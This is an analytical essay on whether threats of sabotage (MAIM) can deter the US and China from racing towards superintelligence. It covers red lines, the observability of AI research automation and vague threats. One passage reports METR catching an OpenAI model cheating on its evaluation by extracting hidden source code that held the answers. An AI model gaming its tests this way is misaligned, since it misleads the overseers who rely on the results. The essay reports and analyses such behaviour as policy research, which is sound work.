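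Americans who negotiated with Chinese officials say that China's objections to slowing down begin with doubt about the danger, which the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed as academic. The Los Angeles Times points to another argument China could make, that American companies are the ones racing towards artificial general intelligence and so are responsible for stopping. China also has reason to object because a freeze at today's level would preserve today's ranking, so the country that is behind would give up more by accepting it, even if the United States proposed it sincerely.

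Americans also suspect a trap. The same newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing wins easier terms by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. A limit would confirm American suspicions if it let China catch up before taking effect, and Chinese suspicions if it took effect immediately.

Taiwan matters to China as territory it claimed long before chips were important, and to the United States as the source of most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that American AI companies need. The 2025 White House strategy says the United States must never depend on an outside power for core components, so this reliance is already an American concern. A blockade of Taiwan would now slow American AI even if no data centres were attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that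 a powerful state could cut off the most advanced AI hardware for months, perhaps years, because its supply chains are so fragile. Washington might therefore interpret a Chinese move against Taiwan as an attack on its AI industry, or Beijing might interpret an American effort to secure chips as support for Taiwanese independence.

A newer dispute concerns model distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that the copy gains much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. In an April 2026 memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale and removing safety protections in the process. The memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times.

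Copying hurts American firms, but it may also give China less reason to fear them. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could stay competitive by stealing model weights even if its own industry fell behind. Distillation narrows the gap in a similar way. If Washington succeeds in protecting its models, as both the 2025 strategy and the June order require, the gap will widen and China's motive for sabotage will grow. Washington can therefore make a crisis more likely by protecting an interest that almost every American official would call legitimate, though that is hardly a reason to tolerate theft.

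### Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike

Second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an enemy's first strike, typically missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. While they survive, a nuclear attack on their owner is close to suicidal. A state that loses them has to rely on its enemy's restraint. If all nuclear powers share any interest, it is probably protecting these forces.

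According to the White House strategy of August 2026, an enemy that wanted to disarm the United States would have to find submarines across the oceans, destroy missiles dispersed over a vast territory and deal with bombers that can go on alert. The strategy concludes that "no single breakthrough defeats all three." A Chinese AI that did defeat all three would threaten something Washington has plainly said it values.

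*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI might help states track mobile launchers and submarines. Drones could watch launchers for long periods while software combined many streams of intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Better pattern recognition could also help navies decide where to search.

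Horowitz doubts that this would be enough. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Underwater drones have little power and communicate badly. Watching even British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. These are strong reasons for calm in the near term, but he says the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. He also confines his analysis to AI built for particular tasks. A much more general system that also sped up research on batteries and sensors would remove some of these obstacles.

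A government's beliefs about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack can matter before a rival's AI can actually threaten them. Horowitz argues that states with high confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A state that fears a disarming attack has more reason to automate its warning systems or let local commanders launch without further orders. Believing that a rival can find its submarines could have this effect even if the belief is false.

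A red line around second-strike forces would be narrower and more credible than one around AI leadership. States could still dispute it, because each wants its own forces to survive and may be happy to see its rival's become vulnerable. The 2025 White House strategy calls for a missile shield over the American homeland and aims to leave no adversary able to "hold America at risk". The phrase appears in a passage about infrastructure, but taken literally it would rule out China's deterrent, whose purpose is to hold America at risk. Washington and Beijing could both declare second-strike forces off limits and still disagree about whether an AI that improves missile defence threatens them.

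### Russia's large arsenal and weak AI industry

Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal but no AI industry comparable to the American or Chinese one, so it is likely to judge foreign AI mainly by its effect on Russian nuclear forces. Horowitz suggests that Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional arms, may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. He thinks this could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, an underwater vehicle that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. People dispute whether a working Poseidon exists.

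Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows the use of nuclear weapons if an enemy acts against state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An AI-driven cyberattack on Russian nuclear command could plausibly meet that condition. On an ordinary reading, an American model that could mount such an attack but never did would not meet it, so the doctrine gives more guidance about acts than about capabilities.

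Hendrycks and Khoja raise the possibility that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, would prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They cite no Russian official, so this is a conjecture about incentives. It still exposes a problem with the word "mutual" in MAIM. Washington can threaten to sabotage Chinese AI in return for an attack on its own, but a similar threat would do little to deter Moscow, which has much less AI to lose. And a level of AI that Washington and Beijing had both accepted might still frighten Russia, which takes no part in their dialogue.

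### Do governments think AI threatens their survival?

MAIM depends on governments fearing a rival's AI enough to attack it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they will. A state would have to know that a rival was about to dominate it, and would have to prefer the risk of war. They observe that governments today regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A government would need great confidence in a theory about superintelligence to reverse that judgement, and it might still have doubts when it was too late to act. The theory could also be wrong, because AI progress may come without a sudden jump and states may be able to protect their nuclear forces from AI-enabled attack.

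Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services, whose job is to spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when the stakes are low, do not need much persuading. In their view, many American analysts already understand the argument about AI dominance, and Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that what governments regard as normal changes with strategic realities, and give the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

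Their first point is that intelligence officers have prepared an attack on a data centre, but this does not show that a president would order it. Their comparison with 1930 also has a gap. Governments changed their minds about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima had shown what one bomb did to a city, but there might be no similar demonstration of a rival's AI until it was too late to stop it.

The official statements of 2026 mostly support Wildeford and Delaney's view. In its August strategy, the White House says that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The strategy lists AI with biotechnology and quantum technology, calls the implications and timing uncertain, and proposes that America lead the field so that a breakthrough does not take it by surprise. It says mutual restraint can sometimes serve American interests,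 but its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space. None of these passages describes a rival's AI project as an approaching attack. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, makes the stakes sound total, but he may have meant only that AI would decide economic competition.

China's statements give even less reason to think it would fight. If its negotiators tell Americans that runaway AI is an academic worry, Beijing will have trouble convincing Washington that it would risk war to prevent it. Chinese and American leaders could both be more worried in private, but a fear that a government hides or denies does little to make its threats believable to the other side.

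Hendrycks and Khoja have better evidence that opinion can move quickly. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May that the Trump administration had dropped its indifference to AI talks with China in a matter of weeks, during the alarm over Mythos. But the two governments then explored an emergency channel, which suggests that they saw a danger to manage together at least as much as a rival's bid for dominance.

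### How a company's progress comes to look like a state's intention

American AI companies pursue better models for commercial reasons and do not need Washington's approval for their research plans. Patell and Guest found that Chinese military analysts have discounted this distinction between companies and the state before, and American policy in 2026 gave them more reason to do so. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum that tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial technology to their missions. Under the June order, developers can show the government their most capable models before other partners get them, and the NSA director decides which models qualify. In 2025, the White House had already written that its relationships with private companies support network defence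 and offensive cyber operations.

The company has defence contracts, an intelligence agency tests its models, and the president describes its lead as the nation's. If the company then automates its research, a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the United States has decided to seek dominance, even though the decision came from a few executives who wanted to beat a competitor in San Francisco.

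Washington reads Chinese companies the same way. According to the White House, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to direct private business, and even American investment, towards global technological dominance. On that view, a Chinese start-up's new model is evidence of the Party's plans, whatever the founders intended. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community find it so hard to believe China is concentrating on applications that they wonder about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

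Executives add to the confusion when they talk about their goals. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Neither man was announcing American policy, but to a foreign reader the remarks closely match the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. An American diplomat could answer that the government is not directing the companies, since the June order expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. A Chinese diplomat might reply that Washington could restrain the companies if it wished, and is responsible for choosing not to.

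## Can a rival tell whether an AI threshold has been crossed?

Suppose Beijing has decided which American AI systems it will not tolerate and wants to know whether a company has built one. The company's own staff are best placed to answer, since they can run any test on the model and talk to everyone who trained it. But in 2026 even they were sometimes unsure what their models could do.

### One model with three scores

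METR, an American non-profit, measures AI models by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

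METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it excluded them. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

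If Beijing had drawn a red line at tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it on one scoring method and above it on the other two. Governments could agree on what the model did in the test and still disagree about whether it had crossed the line. The right method may also depend on what the rival fears. An employer would sensibly count cheating as failure, but a government worried about cyberattacks might think that a model that hacks its test has shown the very skill it is worried about.

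METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but a foreign government would have to trust numbers from the company under suspicion. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions, but a Chinese official would have to take that on trust too.

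OpenAI itself took some weeks to classify a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and in September it declared that the model had. Such uncertainty is a good enough reason for a company to lock down a model, but a rival with a red line at the Critical level would have had to decide in the meantime whether to treat a possible crossing as an actual one.

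### On what day did AI research become automated?

Intelligence recursion, the fully autonomous AI research that MAIM is chiefly meant to deter, is a good test case because Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to the company, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or had a larger role. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

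About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time that month. That was several times the number in Hendrycks's example of a red line, but people still supervised the agents. Beijing's two imaginary advisers could therefore have had the same argument about Anthropic.

The figure of 26% also depends on many small decisions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. This is a serious attempt at measurement, but a stricter grader or different categories could have produced a different number. A foreign government also might not accept a measurement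 graded by the company's own AI.

Another Anthropic threshold looks sharper because it concerns results. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In its August risk report, Anthropic again said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

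Anthropic then let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

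METR's estimate for October does not settle the matter either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

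METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for that share of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is short of two years of progress in one. This is the simplest calculation, and there are others. Yet thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that "it looks like" the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

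The date depends on how the threshold is defined. If it means that AI leads a noticeable share of the research, Anthropic crossed it between February and August 2026. If it means that research moves twice as fast, the company may have crossed it by the middle of July, or by October, or not at all. If it means that AI does the research without people, the company had not crossed it in August, and METR found in October that research still advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through AI working alone. Cold War governments also argued over measurements, including the size of each other's underground nuclear tests, but each test took place on a particular day.

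A foreign government would have had much less evidence than METR, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A spy could perhaps steal the full version, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Even with every document METR had, the Chinese government might therefore not have known whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

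### What shows from outside

MAIM requires the United States and China each to see how far the other's AI has advanced. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both are likely to fail, partly because they would be watching the wrong things. The MAIM paper emphasises computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data, none of which satellites can photograph, could matter just as much.

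His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. The case shows that intelligence agencies can miss an important algorithmic advance, but it is weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek was catching up cheaply rather than pulling ahead.

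METR's findings at Anthropic are stronger evidence for Arnold's view. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an observer who had counted Anthropic's chips perfectly and assumed that progress would keep pace with them would have missed it. Released models would not have helped the observer much either. Infobae reports that a document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models not yet released.

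The size of data centres makes some things hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest ones give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Barnett and Scher (2025) are sceptical of deterrence by sabotage, but in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they agree that states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, and that threats of sabotage are stable only while visibility stays high.

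But this only makes the project visible, and neither Washington nor Beijing doubts that the other has large AI projects. A capability threshold depends on what the machines are doing. The same data center can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run research agents at night, using about as much electricity for both. A rival can estimate how much AI work a country could do from its chips, power lines and buildings, but can learn little from them about whether people still direct the research or whether a new method has doubled what each chip can do.

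Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. The US government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, take this for a sudden push towards superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new AI architecture and do nothing while China gained an unmatched lead.

He gives several reasons why better spying may not prevent these mistakes. A breakthrough could come faster than agencies can recognise it. Agencies would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, and the rival may not distinguish monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false reports that its AI is backward, while companies can exaggerate their progress to attract investors.

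The United States may have to judge Chinese AI on less evidence than China has about American AI. Arnold thinks Chinese agencies can track their rival's progress more easily for now, because security at American laboratories is lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own people more closely for foreign spies. Chinese companies publish many of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but a published model reveals little about the better one a company keeps for itself.

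### Small steps, late gains and a circular threat

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, thinks the proposal's main weakness is its lack of clear red lines that a rival can monitor. The Anthropic figures illustrate his point about salami tactics. The share of research that Claude led grew by an average of just over four percentage points a month between February and August. A rival would have struggled to justify attacking at 22% after tolerating 18%.

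The word "tactics" is a little misleading here because it implies a plan. A state that takes a neighbour's territory bit by bit usually does so deliberately, and may stop if another state challenges it. Anthropic's engineers only had to use each new model a bit more than the last one. This could have happened without any official in Washington planning it, so a warning to Washington might not have slowed it.

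A test result is valid only for the model as it was when tested, because later training and tools can extend the model's abilities. Developers have also been unable to predict how good their next model will be at particular tasks, such as finding flaws in software. A company trying to stay below a rival's threshold could therefore cross it by accident and find out afterwards.

Because breakout could be so quick, Abecassis describes waiting until automated researchers are deployed as reacting at the last possible moment. States could set the threshold earlier, at models good enough to do such research. That would give more warning but forbid much more, since those are largely the same models that people want for ordinary programming.

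Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. Beijing's threat to sabotage an American project if it crossed a certain line would be believable only if Beijing could tell when the project had crossed it, and Beijing would need the inspections to tell.

A state could punish a rival for refusing inspections, which anyone can see, instead of for crossing the threshold. Abecassis suggests something similar: threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. He regards this as apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Punishing refusal would remove the need to know whether the threshold had been crossed, but Beijing would be threatening a company that might have done nothing except keep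 its trade secrets.

### Does a slow recursion help?

Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could run its course before anyone outside responds, and Hendrycks and Khoja read him as meaning days to weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proved too short, they say, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

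The last point seems right. Washington and Beijing would misread each other's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But MAIM gives each side a reason to act on its reading, so it has to handle bad evidence better than a policy of doing nothing does.

The reply about timing answers the fear of a sudden leap more convincingly than it answers salami tactics. A recursion that takes two years leaves time for a response once a rival has recognised it, but it may also be harder to recognise because each month differs so little from the one before. METR's view that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by 15 July became public nearly four months later, even though METR had been working with the company's consent. A delay like that is tolerable if a recursion takes two years, but it would use up more than half the time if the recursion takes six months.

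Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that, under their definition and by METR's account of the research, no recursion was under way at Anthropic in October 2026. Being able to give this answer is an advantage of drawing the line at full autonomy. The drawback is that nearly all of the gradual, observable change happens before that line is crossed, and METR already saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

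### How much should a government believe an alarm?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how imperfect monitoring affects a government's confidence. Suppose that, before new intelligence arrives, Washington sees a 10% chance that a Chinese project has crossed a certain threshold. Its agencies raise an alarm in 80% of cases where a project has crossed the threshold (the detection rate) and in 20% of cases where it has not (the false-alarm rate).

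Now imagine 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the project has crossed the line, and the agencies raise 80 correct alarms. In the other 900 it has not, and they raise 180 false ones. That makes 260 alarms, of which 80 are correct, so the chance that the project has crossed the line after an alarm is 80/260, or about 31%. In general, if *p* is the initial chance, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance after an alarm is

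*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Agencies that catch four out of five crossings would still be wrong in more than two thirds of their alarms, because innocent cases far outnumber crossings. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which varies in the table while the other two numbers stay fixed.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 cases | Chance that the project has crossed the line, after an alarm |
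|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 31% |
| 10% | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |

Catching more of the real crossings helps much less. If the agencies detected every crossing but still had a 20% false-alarm rate, the chance that a project had crossed the line, given an alarm, would rise only from 31% to 36%. The absence of an alarm is fairly informative even with the original numbers, since a project that sets off no alarm has less than a 3% chance of having crossed the line.

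If a second agency with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the alarm was correct would rise to 64%, provided the two agencies made their mistakes independently. Two agencies that inferred a breakthrough from the same shipment of chips would have only one piece of evidence. Arnold's advice to track algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware makes sense because it gives agencies separate sources of evidence.

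The initial estimate matters too. An adviser who had started at 30% instead of 10% would put the chance after the first alarm at 63%, so two people in the same meeting could read the same report and disagree about whether the project had probably crossed the line. Neither would be making a mistake in arithmetic. (How likely a crossing must be before a government would attack is a further question, on which they might also disagree.)

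Real governments would be worse off than this example suggests. Nobody knows the alarms' error rates, because there is no record of past crossings to check them against. The calculation also assumes that a project either has or has not crossed the line, but the dispute over Anthropic's pace shows that people with the same data may not agree on whether it has.

The accused side may have evidence that would clear it, but sharing that evidence can be risky. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would risk showing others how to go faster. A company that Beijing wrongly suspected of crossing a threshold would have the same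 problem, because the best proof of what its research can't yet do may be a detailed account of how that research works.

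## When does a vague threat deter better than a precise one?

Even if Beijing could see exactly what an American company had built, it would still have to decide how much to tell Washington about its red line. If it announced that it would sabotage any project in which more than 50,000 AI agents did research without human direction, the company could run 49,000 and feel safe. If Beijing said only that it would not tolerate reckless automation, the company would have to guess, and a cautious company might stop well short of anything Beijing minded.

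The main argument for vagueness is that a rival facing a precise line knows how far it can go at no risk. International law draws a fairly clear line at the use of armed force. Maass (2025) describes how aggressors in the "gray zone" between peace and war stay below that line, imposing losses on other states while discouraging them from fighting back.

A vague threat also helps when a state does not yet know which research methods will turn out to be dangerous. If Beijing set a threshold based on the number of agents, it could miss a system that works differently. If it has said little, it can adjust its position later without seeming to break its word.

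### Does a vague threat leave a government free to do nothing?

A government may also hope that a vague threat will be easier to abandon. Leaders tend to feel that they must carry out their threats, even when they would rather not. Scott Sagan (2000) called this the commitment trap in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*. He was writing about the American policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which officials refused to say whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

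Sagan doubts that this refusal avoids the trap. He lists five things that affect whether an adversary believes a threat: the interests at stake, the damage the adversary could do in return, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and how much backing down would hurt the leader's reputation. An adversary can estimate the first four before the threat is made, so a threat changes only the last, and it adds to deterrence by making it harder for the leader to back down. A threat vague enough to leave the president free to do nothing therefore adds very little.

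His best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, without saying what he would do. After American intelligence found the missiles in October, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. Because he had said otherwise, he thought doing nothing had become riskier. Moscow had decided to send the missiles before Kennedy gave his warnings, so they came too late to deter anyone but still constrained him.

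Cuba shows that vague words can bind a president, but Kennedy named the weapons he objected to and was vague only about his response. A government that has been vague about where its line lies can back out more easily by saying that nothing has crossed it, as the Biden administration did over Rafah. Sagan's logic still applies, though, because a rival can also see that way out.

Governments also find it hard to stay vague. Sagan recounts how in 1998, when calculated ambiguity was still official policy, the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. Two years earlier, a Pentagon official had named the nuclear bomb he would choose to destroy a Libyan chemical plant. Strong protests led the Pentagon to publicly deny considering nuclear weapons against the plant. American AI policy involves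 several agencies and some company executives who speak freely in public, so a deliberately vague position on AI might become clearer, or change, without anyone deciding that it should.

Sagan's alternative was to promise prompt and devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would be much more willing to order. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he still wanted the United States to replace calculated ambiguity. The equivalent for AI would be to name a penalty the government would actually impose, such as cutting off a company's chip supplies, instead of hinting at missile strikes.

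### A danger that neither side fully controls

A vague red line is different from what Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called the threat that leaves something to chance, though the two are easy to confuse. Barash, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, retells Schelling's story of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. One wants the other to give in. He can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. In a similar story from History News Network, nobody would believe one person's threat to drag both people off a cliff, but a threat to take a 60 percent chance of doing so might be believable.

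The climber's threat can work even though carrying it out deliberately would be mad, because he could fall without ever deciding to. A state that draws a vague red line does have to decide whether to carry out its threat, and its rival is unsure only about what it will decide. If Beijing's leaders would not order a missile strike on an American data centre, being vague about when they would do so doesn't make them any more likely to order one.

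Some lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder could create the kind of danger Schelling had in mind. Suppose Chinese hackers began to interfere with the power supply of American data centres. Each intrusion might accidentally black out a nearby hospital and set off retaliation neither government had planned. Washington might then hold its companies back even if it was sure Beijing would never choose war.

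This sort of threat gives up the freedom that vagueness is supposed to preserve, because Beijing would share the danger and could not be sure of stopping in time. A government can use both kinds of threat, by hinting at an unspecified line while taking risky steps, but it should know which one it is relying on. Otherwise it may believe it has kept its options open when it has put the outcome partly beyond its control.

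### What a rival can do with an unclear line

A clear line is useful because both sides can recognize it. In Schelling's example of poison gas, enemies can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. By that standard, "no fully autonomous research" is a better line than "not too much automation". A ceiling of 50,000 agents is more precise than either, but it is arbitrary, and the company might reasonably ask why the limit isn't 60,000.

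The period before two states have found such limits may be especially dangerous. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) see some indication that international crises are most volatile early on, when the parties often do not yet clearly understand each other's red lines.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) adds the fait accompli to the usual account of a crisis, in which each side tries to prove its resolve. In a fait accompli, one state takes what it wants and leaves the other to accept the loss or start a fight. He argues that red lines invite this if they have any of four weaknesses, which include being imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. An imprecise AI line would let a company argue that its latest step was allowed. An incomplete one might limit the size of a training run but not the number of runs a developer can combine, which would leave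 a way around it. A company could cross an unverifiable line in secret and reveal the finished system afterwards.

Altman tested the theory on the Cuban missile crisis and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without firing on anyone. The Western powers then flew supplies in, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft. Each side looked for a move that the other could prevent only by using force first.

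AI development suits small moves of this kind. *Salami Tactics* (2021) lists five conditions that make a stepwise advance attractive: retaliation would be costly, the other side is unlikely to reverse the gain, each step is easy to take, the advancing state can calm fears about its next step, and there is more to gain afterwards. Gradual automation like Anthropic's meets most of these conditions. A company can truthfully describe each step as ordinary software engineering, and no foreign state can erase what the company's researchers have learned about which methods work.

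The theory assumes that states are reluctant to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that neither India nor Pakistan has shown much of this reluctance. States may also be quicker to sabotage computers than to shoot down aircraft. If so, a company that went slightly past an AI threshold would run a greater risk than the Western pilots did.

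Altman wrote in slides published by the research company NSI (2018) that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea", and that tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis. He meant small forces that an attacker would have to fight, such as the Western garrisons in Berlin, rather than the AI capabilities that Karnofsky calls tripwires. Foreign inspectors inside a data centre might serve a similar purpose, because a company would have to expel them before it could cross the line unseen.

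### An example with a hidden line

An invented example shows when hiding a threshold helps deter a rival. The rival gains one unit of benefit for each unit of AI capability it builds, up to a maximum of 80. If its capability reaches the threshold, it suffers a one-off penalty, *L*. In one version the rival knows the threshold is 60, and in the other it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The rival chooses its capability level once and cares only about its average result.

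With the known line, the rival can stop just short of 60 and keep almost 60 units, or go to 80 and keep 80 − *L*. It stops if the penalty is greater than 20. With the hidden line, if it builds up to some level *x* between 40 and 80, the chance that it reaches the line is (*x* − 40)/40. Its average result is

*x* − *L*(*x* − 40)/40.

Each unit beyond 40 therefore adds one unit of benefit and *L*/40 units of expected penalty. The rival does best to stop at 40 if *L* is greater than 40, and to go to 80 if *L* is less than 40.

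| Penalty | Known line at 60 | Hidden line between 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Goes to 80 | Goes to 80 |
| 30 | Stops just short of 60 | Goes to 80 |
| 60 | Stops just short of 60 | Stops at 40 |

Vagueness makes the heavy threat more effective and the light one useless. The rival can avoid crossing a known line by giving up only the last 20 units, and a penalty of 30 is enough to persuade it to do so. If the line is hidden, it has to give up 40 units to be safe, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is severe.

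Doubt about whether the threatener will act lowers the expected penalty. If the rival sees only an even chance that the threatener will impose a penalty of 60, the expected penalty is 30, which is enough to deter it from crossing the known line but not the hidden one. A government whose resolve is in doubt should therefore be clearer about where its line lies.

MAIM's escalation ladder runs from espionage to missile strikes, and the example suggests that how vague a threat should be depends on its rung. If Beijing can credibly threaten only to spoil a training run or two, it should say fairly precisely what would provoke this. Hints might be enough if an American company believed it could lose its data centres, but a rival is least likely to believe the heaviest threats.

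The example is heavily simplified. The threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and the rival doesn't retaliate and never worries that it will be attacked even if it complies. The rival also has to jump straight to its chosen level, while a real one could advance a little at a time and watch for a reaction.

Correcting that last omission removes most of the benefit of hiding the line. Suppose the rival moves in small steps, learns at once if it has reached the line, and can continue to 80 after incurring the penalty. With a penalty of 60, its best plan is now to go from 40 to 50 and stop there if nothing has happened. It has a one in four chance of reaching the line on the way. If it does, it incurs the penalty and continues to 80, because it faces no further penalty. Its average result is ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 20 = 42.5, which is better than stopping at 40. Its average capability is 57.5,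 almost what the known line would have allowed, and the threatener has to carry out its threat a quarter of the time.

Russia made frequent nuclear threats over Western arms for Ukraine but never said exactly which weapons would provoke it. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* concludes that these threats had some success in limiting Western aid. The aid nevertheless grew to include tanks, F-16 aircraft and long-range missiles. Defense Priorities notes that, as Ukraine's supporters crossed one perceived red line after another, some commentators decided they no longer had to worry about escalation at all. Gould-Davies argues that Russia "has no red lines", only options whose risks and benefits it keeps reassessing. If he is right, each delivery could have changed how Moscow was prepared to respond to the next, so Western governments were not finding a fixed line by trial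 and error.

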